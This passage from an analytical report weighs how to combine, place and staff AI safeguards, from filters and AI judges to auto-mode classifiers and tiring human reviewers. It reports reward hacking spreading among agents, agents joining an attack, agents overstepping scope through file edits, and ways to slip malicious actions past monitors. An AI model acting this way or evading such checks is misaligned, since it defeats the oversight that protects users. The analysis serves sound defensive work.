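| 40–75 | 7/10 | 71% |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 56% |

A designer who becomes more cautious withdraws the AI from the most clear-cut group first. Only a tenth of patients over 75 would benefit from treatment, so under any restriction a misaligned AI could harm at least nine in ten of those it treats. Restrictions protect patients much better when the odds of benefit are nearly even. The AI also has less to add in clear-cut cases, because the default is already right for most people, yet many organisations would be inclined to hand over those cases.

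If harm is worse than benefit is good, the dividing line moves from one half to

harm/(harm + benefit),

which is the filter threshold from earlier, seen from the other side. When harm counts 19 times as much as benefit, the designer should treat only patients with at least a 95% chance of benefiting.

The model makes strong assumptions about the AI, which is either perfectly aligned with the designer or exactly opposed, and which knows everything about how the data relate to the results. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and designers who learn from experience to later work. The data restrictions may be the hardest part to apply, because the designer has to know the most that the data could reveal, and a capable AI may infer a great deal from records that look harmless. The Bayesian reply applies here too, because a designer with η = 5/8 makes the same choices as someone who believes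 that the worst case has a 62.5% chance and the best case 37.5%.

### Dividing a lab's computing power

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses minimax regret to decide how much of its computing power an AI lab should devote to safety research. Its scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At the start, the lab gives 50% of its computing power to making its models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If nothing changes, within 18 months it builds an AI that far surpasses the best human experts, and the scenario assumes a 75% chance of a catastrophic loss of human control along the way.

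A regulator can change the shares, but customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received in that period, and no advance may be delayed by more than 12 months. The regulator has to fix the shares before finding out which of the 13 possibilities Gan lists for how safety research works is true. These differ, for example, in how productive the research is and whether it also makes models more capable.

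Gan calculated the chance of catastrophe for 11,804 ways of dividing the computing power under each of the 13 possibilities. A division's regret under a possibility is how much higher its chance of catastrophe is than that of the best division under that possibility. The regulator picks the division within budget whose largest regret across the 13 possibilities is smallest. This rule doesn't require knowing how likely each possibility is.

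If customers can immediately use the computing power freed when the lab finishes its capability research, the best division is 50% for capability research, 14.5% for safety and 35.5% for customers. Customers then do better to accept less service now than to wait longer for the extra power. If they can't use the extra power, a delay harms them less, and the best division is 41% for capability research, 14% for safety and 45% for customers.

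The table gives some results for the first case.

| How safety research works | Chance of catastrophe with no change | With the chosen division | Regret, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 75.00% | 58.05% | 0.00 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.92% | 96.75% | 0.00 |
| Half as productive again | 51.11% | 30.71% | 0.00 |
| Also makes models more capable | 75.00% | 58.68% | 5.44 |
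| Also makes models more capable, and grows with total computing power | 59.22% | 36.18% | 5.90 |
| Danger continues after the period ends | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0.00 |

Uncertainty about how productive safety research is adds almost no regret, because productivity greatly changes the level of risk but hardly changes which affordable division is best. Nearly all the regret comes from the possibility that safety research also speeds up capability research. If it does, extra safety work causes less delay and costs customers less, so a regulator who knew this could afford more of it. Learning whether this happens would cut the worst-case regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would leave it at 5.90.

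Keeping the shares of spending fixed raises the chance of catastrophe more than ignorance does in any of the 13 cases. In the baseline, with the same limit on lost services, the best fixed division leaves a 57.68% chance of catastrophe. Spending heavily on safety research early and less later reduces it to 51.01%, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the future danger.

The calculation needs no probabilities for the 13 possibilities, but within each one Gan assumes exactly how danger grows with capability. The result also depends on how regret is measured. In the last row of the table, the chosen division raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 130, but this is a gain of less than one percentage point. Gan notes that measuring regret by the underlying hazard could rank the divisions differently in such cases.

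In that same row, a division with zero regret still leaves a 99.25% chance of catastrophe. Regret compares a choice only with the listed alternatives, and this list excludes stopping development because delays are limited to 12 months.

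## How should several safeguards be combined and placed?

Safeguards overlap in what they prevent, unlike the newsvendor's newspapers, where each copy is as good as the last. If one filter already blocks most harmful actions, a second can help only with those that get past the first. A safeguard's value is therefore the loss it removes given the safeguards already in place, which may be far less than it would remove alone.

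Suppose each of two filters misses 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, the second filter misses 10% of what the first misses, so together they miss 1%. But both may tend to miss the same actions. If the second misses 60% of what the first misses, together they miss 6%. Adding the second filter then lowers the combined miss rate by 4 percentage points instead of 9, even though its own miss rate is still 10%.

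A second filter adds false alarms, because either filter can block an action. If each filter wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, independently of the other, the second adds about 475 false alarms per 10,000 actions. If 10 of those 10,000 actions are dangerous, a second filter whose misses overlap with the first's stops 0.4 more of them on average. It is worth adding only if a miss is more than about 1,200 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the two filters' misses were independent, the threshold would be about 530 times.

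### Measuring the overlap

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run, using 560 actions that should be blocked. Two AI judges (language models that read an action and give a verdict) each missed 10.5% of them. Together the judges missed 5.2%, but they would have missed only 1.1% if their errors were independent. A set of 174 fixed rules that look for suspicious patterns in the text missed 13.4% on its own but only 1.3% when paired with one of the judges, about what independent errors would produce.

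The weaker safeguard was the better one to add, and this was also true in larger combinations. Yang tried adding either the rules or a fourth judge to each possible trio of AI judges. The rules caught 17 to 28 actions that a trio had missed, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. (An action that a judge referred to a person counts as a miss.) Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any trio had missed.

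Independence is not enough to make a safeguard useful. The original rules missed 53% of 87 harmful actions from areas they did not cover, such as cloud services. Yang's test also did not include an attacker who adapts, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

### Shared blind spots

AI developers often rely on defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that a system stays safe even if some fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to the idea. The main threat to defence in depth is common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

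*SAGE* (2026), a design for layered guardrails, includes a proof that adding layers can't guarantee a joint miss rate below the probability of a failure common to all of them. Suppose 1% of harmful actions exploit a flaw that every filter shares, and each filter independently misses 10% of the rest. Two filters together miss about 2% of harmful actions and three miss about 1.1%, but adding more can't bring the rate below 1%.

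Repeating a check also has diminishing value because the errors that survive it are the ones most likely to pass it again. Suppose 80 of 100 wrong answers each have a 10% chance of passing a given check, and the other 20 always pass. The first check removes 72 on average, the second about 7 and the third fewer than one. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, worked out the general case. If a wrong answer passes each check with probability α, and α varies among wrong answers, the share that survives k checks is the average of α^k. This is larger than (average α)^k when k is greater than 1.

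In Han's example, half of all answers start out wrong and a check passes 30% of wrong answers on average. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.3 between two checks of the same wrong answer.

| Checks | Accepted answers that are wrong, if checks are independent | Accepted answers that are wrong, if checks are correlated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
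| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

If a correct answer is worth $1,000, a wrong one is worth nothing and each check costs $1, the best number of checks is 6 if they are independent and 15 if they are correlated. The share of wrong answers is still about 13 times as high with the 15 correlated checks as with the 6 independent ones. These figures assume that the checks never reject a correct answer. Han advises changing the kind of check instead of adding more of the same kind.

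There is good evidence that AI checkers share blind spots. Han cites a study of 14 open models in which an average of 64.5% of the models' own errors survived their self-checks, although the models caught the same errors when these came from outside. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI judges from seven model families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, where independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. Kohli estimates the number of independent judges that a panel of n is worth as

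n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With ρ at 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6.

Using models from different companies may help a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, but Yang found no clear benefit from mixing vendors. Using more accurate models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors tend to be more similar.

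People share blind spots too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which people independently wrote programs that failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. But a firm that uses AI to check AI may be at greater risk from shared blind spots, because the checker can have much the same training as the agent. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence. According to *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), training the agent on work that the checker accepted can make the problem worse, because it teaches the agent the errors that the checker can't detect.

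### Failures that spread between agents

One agent's failure can also cause other agents to fail. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to test whether cheating spreads among them. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test, which every correct program failed. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the exact answer the test required.

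Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's earlier code. Software labelled code in the record "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, while the record was still empty, 33% cheated. A follow-up experiment traced this rise to a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed. Of the agents who later saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

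Cheating also spread without the "accepted" label. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats but didn't stop cheating from spreading. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat also cheated. A firm that judged its safety by the reviewer's miss rate would have been badly misled.

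These rates may not carry over to ordinary work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had a test that no honest agent could pass. About 80% of the agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, no agent cheated.

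Still, the experiments show why a firm shouldn't assume by default that its agents act independently. If 100 agents each have a 7% chance of cheating and do act independently, more than 20 will cheat on the same day only extremely rarely. But if they share a record, one accepted cheat could lead most of them to cheat that day. A bell curve would then badly underestimate how much cheating reviewers face on the worst days.

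Agents may find ways to coordinate even when a firm tries to keep them apart. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes an incident in which roughly 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one agent assigned jobs to the others. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, concludes from this and two other incidents that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups.

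### Choosing under a budget

A firm that can't afford every safeguard could rank them by the loss each removes per dollar and buy from the top of the list. In this invented example, the firm expects to lose $1 million a year without safeguards and can choose from three that cost $30,000 each. Two are AI judges that each miss 10% of the losses and catch only 40% of what the other misses. The third is a set of rules that misses half the losses, independently of the judges.

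| | Loss removed alone | Loss removed after the first judge | Loss removed after the first judge and the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First judge | $900,000 | | |
| Second judge | $900,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Rules | $500,000 | $50,000 | |

The two judges rank first when each safeguard is assessed alone. But once the firm has one judge, the rules are the better purchase, and after it adds the rules, the second judge would cost $30,000 and remove $20,000 of losses. The firm should therefore rank the remaining safeguards again after every purchase and stop when none would remove more in losses than it costs.

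Ranking safeguards by the losses they remove per dollar can still go wrong when a single safeguard takes up much of the budget. Suppose the budget is $100,000. One safeguard costs $60,000 and removes $240,000 of losses, and two others cost $50,000 each and remove $175,000 each, with no overlap. The first removes the most per dollar, but buying it leaves too little for either of the others. The firm would do better to buy the other two, which together remove $350,000. When safeguards don't overlap, the ranking never falls short of the best choice by more than the losses the first safeguard that didn't fit would have removed, so the problem is small if each safeguard takes up little of the budget.

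Ranking safeguards one at a time can also overlook those that work only together. One of Yang's judges, GPT-5.5, referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person. Its miss rate is 1.4% if someone stops all 47 and 9.8% if nobody stops any. Much of this judge's value therefore depends on having a reviewer, and a reviewer who receives no referrals is useless. A firm should evaluate such pairs as a single purchase.

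For filters and judges, the firm can test every combination. It needs only a set of test actions and a record of which safeguards catch each one. Ten safeguards make 1,024 combinations, which a computer can score almost instantly from that record.

The best combination may still fall short of what the firm needs. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula for the smallest share of an agent's outputs that a firm must review to reach a target level of quality:

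(target − share already correct)/(share incorrect × share of errors that reviewers fix).

If 55% of outputs are correct without review, reviewers fix 65% of the errors they see, and the target is 80% correct, the firm must review at least 85% of outputs. It could review fewer if it could tell which ones were likely to be wrong.

### Checking everything or nothing

Factories have long faced the question of how many items to inspect. The statistician W. Edwards Deming, known for work on quality control, recommended inspecting either every item or none when the costs are constant. Let c be the cost of inspecting one item, p the chance that it is defective, and L the loss from letting a defective one through. If the factory inspects a share s of its items and inspection catches every defect, the average cost per item is

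s × c + (1 − s) × p × L.

As s rises, this cost changes at a constant rate, c − pL. The factory should therefore inspect everything if pL is greater than c, because each additional inspection saves money, and nothing if pL is smaller. Inspecting a fifth of the items can never be cheaper than both extremes. This is the same test as in the cost-loss rule, and the Claude model that checked financial drafts followed much the same pattern.

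Suppose a review costs $10 and a harmful action does $200 of damage. The firm should review every action of a type that is harmful 10% of the time and none of a type that is harmful 1% of the time, rather than review a tenth of each type.

The rule assumes that the firm knows p. If it doesn't, or if p may have changed with a new model, reviewing a small sample of the low-risk actions is worthwhile because it helps the firm estimate p. The rule also fails if costs aren't constant, for example because reviewers get tired.

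### When unreviewed errors spread

Costs also stop being constant when one error leads to others. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a hidden instruction to ignore a rival's prices. It places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. They model such cases with

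T(a) = cᵣ(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa),

where T is the average cost per action, a is the share of actions that go ahead without review, cᵣ is the cost of a review, and h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action before any spreading. The number β measures how much unreviewed errors add to one another. The cost is lowest where its slope, −cᵣ + h + 2βha, is zero, which gives

a = (cᵣ − h)/(2βh).

The firm should review everything if the result is negative and nothing if it is above 1. When β = 0, the errors don't spread, and the model reduces to Deming's rule. The table uses β = 1.5, as Darapaneni and colleagues do, and a review cost of $10.

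| Expected harm, h | Best share without review | Cost per action at that share | Cost if the firm reviews nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2.00 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $3.00 | 78% | $7.28 | $7.50 |
| $3.33 | 67% | $7.78 | $8.33 |
| $8.00 | 8% | $9.92 | $20.00 |
| $12.00 | 0% | $10.00 | $30.00 |

Darapaneni and colleagues give 78% as the best share when harm is a third of the review cost, but their formula gives 67%. The formula gives 78% when harm is 0.3 times the review cost.

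Under Deming's rule, the firm would review nothing whenever h is below $10. If errors spread, that is right only below $2.50, and between $2.50 and $10 the firm should review only some actions. Finding the exact share to review often matters little. At $8, for example, reviewing everything costs only 8 cents more per action than the best policy, but reviewing nothing costs twice as much.

The best share without review depends heavily on β. When h is a third of the review cost, that share is 100% if β is 1 and 20% if β is 5. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured β in a real deployment, so a firm can't yet use the formula to set an exact share. The formula does give a reason to review some actions that look too harmless to be worth reviewing.

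### Where to put the checks

The model treats all actions as interchangeable, but a firm can choose which ones to review. Azevedo recommends correcting errors early in a workflow, before other steps build on them. Reid and colleagues also note that an early error in a long task compounds over every later step.

An early check can't catch later mistakes, however. Suppose a job has ten steps, each with a 3% chance of an error, and the last step sends a payment. A check after the first step can catch an error in 3% of jobs, while a check on the finished payment order can do so in 26%. Until the payment goes out, an error only wastes work. If the firm can run only one check, it should usually come just before the first serious, irreversible step.

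Suppose one database deletion in 1,000 is a mistake and the data is worth $1 million. If the firm has no backup, checking a deletion first is worth up to $1,000. If it can restore the data for $20,000, the check is worth up to $20. A $50 review is therefore worth paying for only if there is no backup. Reviewers should start with the steps that the firm can't reverse, and they will have more time for these if the firm makes other steps reversible.

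Vaid's experiments suggest that accepting a piece of work can be hard to reverse too. When an honest agent warned its team about a cheat, 20% of agents still cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already labelled it "accepted". Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.

### Preventing failures or limiting the damage

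Cutting the frequency of failures by 90% reduces the expected loss as much as cutting their average damage by 90%. Suppose a firm has a one-in-ten chance each year of losing $1 million. Prevention that makes failures 90% less frequent leaves a 1% chance of losing $1 million, while recovery that makes them 90% less damaging leaves a 10% chance of losing $100,000. Either safeguard lowers the expected annual loss from $100,000 to $10,000, but a firm that would go bankrupt after losing $1 million should prefer recovery. Using both lowers the expected loss to $1,000, so the second safeguard removes only $9,000, compared with $90,000 for the first, even though the two work independently.

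Recovery is especially useful when losses have a heavy tail or the probabilities are unknown. For instance, a hard spending limit caps what an agent can lose through its purchases, whatever made it go wrong. But recovery is little use against a leak of private data, since nobody can make the recipients forget what they saw. Recovery can also fail from the same cause as the original failure, as when an agent that can delete a database can also delete its backup.

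Vaid tested two forms of recovery. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat. Replacing the agent worked better. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record.

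The damage also depends on how soon the firm notices. Suppose that auditing an agent's logs costs R, faults begin at an average rate of λ a day, and each fault costs d a day until an audit finds it. With an audit every t days, a fault lasts t/2 days on average, so the daily cost is R/t + λdt/2. This is lowest when

t = √(2R/(λd)).

If an audit costs $100, a fault begins once every 100 days on average, and each fault costs $500 a day until an audit finds it, the firm should audit about every six days, at a total cost of about $32 a day. Monthly audits would cost about $78 a day and daily audits about $103. If the fault spreads to other agents while it lasts, its daily cost grows and the firm should audit more often.

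## When does another human checkpoint make things worse?

An extra human checkpoint can weaken the others when the same person has to read all the approval requests. People tire and get used to clicking "approve", so each new request can lower their attention to the rest.

Suppose a reviewer's requests include D dangerous actions on average, and the reviewer catches a share r of them. The firm adds one request that has a chance p of being dangerous, which lowers the share caught by d. The average number of dangerous actions caught then changes by

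p × (r − d) − d × D.

The first term is the gain from reviewing the new request, and the second is the loss on all the others. If D is 5, r is 80% and d is half a percentage point, the new request does more harm than good unless its chance of being dangerous is above 3.1%, even if the reviewer's time is free. Ten extra requests with a 1% chance each would lower the share caught from 80% to 75%. About 1.3 dangerous actions would then get through in total, compared with about 1.1 if those ten went ahead without review.

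If a review costs $10 and a harmful action does $200 of damage, an action is worth sending to this reviewer only when the probability that it is harmful exceeds about 9.4%. The threshold was 5% for the perfect, tireless reviewer considered earlier.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, from June 2026, applies this idea to coding agents. A program gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest wait for a person. The penalty is 1 for interrupting the person over a safe action, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that nobody should allow.

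The author labelled 125 actions by hand, many of them deliberately hard: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as unacceptable. The risk scores separated these groups poorly, so to let nothing dangerous through, the program also had to send nearly all the safe actions to human reviewers. If missing a dangerous action is this much worse than reviewing a safe one, and reviewers never tire, sending them almost everything keeps losses lowest.

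The labels are open to dispute. Three AI reviewers, one prompted to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, labelled the same actions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled only 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less.

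The paper then assumes that a reviewer starts out perfect and gets worse after C requests. The chance of catching a dangerous action at request number ℓ is

1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C),

with a maximum of 1 and a minimum of 0.2. If C is 25, the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions at the 30th request, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Requests before tiring (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the person gets everything |
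| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest share of actions to send to a human reviewer is somewhere between too few and too many, because dangerous actions go ahead unreviewed if the program sends too few, and they reach a reviewer who has stopped reading if it sends too many.

The fatigue in this table is a modelling assumption, and nobody measured it in people. The safest shares are also a poor guide to ordinary work, because two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous. When nearly all actions are harmless, the safest share is probably much lower.

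The model also implies that an extra request worsens the review of only the requests that come after it. A reviewer with a day's requests in a pile could read the riskiest first, and extra ones at the bottom would do no harm. But an agent that stops for approval as it works can't present its requests in that order.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with C at 25, a program that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A program that sent only 26% resisted the attack until about 100 harmless actions. With 250 harmless actions, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against either program.

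### Replacing the approval prompts

The best evidence on human reviewers comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file, and Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, since most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

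Some users avoid approval prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that in 80 of them the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. Adding another prompt can therefore reduce the attention users give the others, and it does more harm if it leads them to turn all the prompts off.

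Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, replaces the prompts with the two-stage classifier described earlier. The agent can read files and make edits within the project without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or the text of files and web pages. This makes the classifier less likely to approve an action because of the agent's arguments or instructions hidden in a web page. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. Auto mode became the default for several plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) now lists it as the default on every plan.

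Before the change, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code in a test environment. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier, tested on the same commands, caught 89%.

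| | Classifier caught it | Classifier missed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester caught it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester missed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the classifier would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands it missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

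Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A person as attentive as these testers would have to read about 175,000 prompts to catch one command that the classifier missed. At ten seconds each, that would take about 490 hours.

The testers' catch rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. *Oversight Has a Capacity* assumed a similar decline, but its model starts with a fresh reviewer who catches everything. Some of the drop may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, because people who click through quickly get there sooner.

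### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The testers also weren't protecting anything of their own, and developers might read more carefully when a bad command could destroy their work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. An obviously dangerous command that has nothing to do with the task is also easy for a classifier to catch.

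The study counted only dangerous commands, so a program that blocked everything would have caught all of them. The false-alarm rate has to come from the March tests described earlier, in which the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. Manual approval would have interrupted the user far more often than the classifier did. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

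Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The figures also don't measure how common such harm is across all sessions.

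Two other tests for Anthropic involved outside firms. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial cases, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with hidden instructions, and none of its attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any approval checks, so there were very few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

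Independent researchers got much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the permitted scope was not, such as a request to clean up files without saying exactly which. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded that scope. One reason is that edits to project files never reach the classifier, and these made up 37% of all actions that changed something. When an agent lacked the usual tool for a job, it often got the same effect by editing a file.

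The classifier did badly even on the 160 actions that reached it. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones (a 70.3% miss rate) and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so blocking at random would have worked about as well on these requests. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's figures, because they chose ambiguous cases on purpose and Anthropic measured ordinary use. They also ran the test before Anthropic's later improvements. Still, a firm whose engineers give vague instructions should expect a miss rate well above 17%.

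A classifier can also fail because a command's text doesn't show what it will do. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a project can define it to delete the source code. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks with harm hidden this way, each with a harmless version that used the same command. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks without approval and in 62.7% with auto mode, which also blocked 3.9% of the harmless versions. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 19.7% without approval and 14.8% with auto mode. Both the agent and the classifier ran on other companies' models, so the study tested the design of auto mode more than the product Anthropic ships.

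Wu and colleagues' system first runs each command in a sandbox and gives an AI approver a report of what changed. Harm fell to 7.8% on the hidden-harm tasks, and the system blocked only 1% of the harmless twins. Without the report, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the twins. A person who sees only the command can judge it no better than a classifier with the same information, and reading it more carefully wouldn't help.

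### Why people still review production changes

Despite its own results, Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier has to infer what the user meant, which the user already knows. In its March article, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

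Whether another review is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that one database deletion in 1,000 is a mistake that would destroy $1 million of data. If the classifier misses 17% of these mistakes, the remaining expected loss is $170 per deletion. A reviewer who catches 80% of those missed mistakes saves $136 per deletion, so a $50 review is worth paying for. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of what the classifier missed, and at that rate the review saves less than $9.

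Anthropic's advice therefore makes sense only if the person reviewing a production change is far more attentive than the testers were. That is plausible for an engineer who reviews three such changes a week, but much less so for one who has already approved 60 commands that day.

### How people check an agent's work

Giving people better information helps but doesn't solve the problem. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless in isolation. In one case, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

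In one study, 80 volunteers each used one of four versions of an approval screen to judge six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's instructions and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
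| Same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The further gain from spelling out the consequence could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half the requests they saw were unsafe. They might do worse in real work, where unsafe requests are rare and people expect to approve.

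The better screen is also harder to justify when unsafe requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, replacing the short description with the best screen prevents about 0.3 misses per 1,000 requests but wrongly refuses about 58 more legitimate ones. That is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 190 times as bad as a wrong refusal, even without counting the almost five extra hours of reading. A firm would do better to use this screen for a small number of risky requests than for all of them.

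More information can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which employees of a large technology firm, 12 in each study, checked the work of a web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent had to compare annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium. It often couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead, and only half of the people affected noticed.

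The researchers then designed a screen that listed the requirements of the task and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. Their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. In the second study, people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable. These samples are very small, but the result is a reason not to judge an approval screen by how confident its users feel.

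Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful when they approve an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who had heard of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after adjusting for how much they used agents. Developers in safety-critical work also reported approving six of seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. Time pressure is one likely reason. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% of the software practitioners surveyed said they sometimes skip or cut short reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

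Sending people fewer approval requests doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. When a model handled some of the safe actions and sent people only ten requests, including all seven overreaching ones, they blocked 53.9%.

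A third group, who wrote their own rules in advance, blocked only about 40% of the bad actions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the bad requests.

Yan's results suggest that cutting the number of requests isn't enough. They don't contradict the evidence on fatigue, though, because 18 requests is a short session and Anthropic's testers did worst after 50. Some of the unrequested actions were also mild. Nearly everyone approved calling the airport to confirm a flight, for example, and people may have been happy with the extra help.

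### What makes a checkpoint effective

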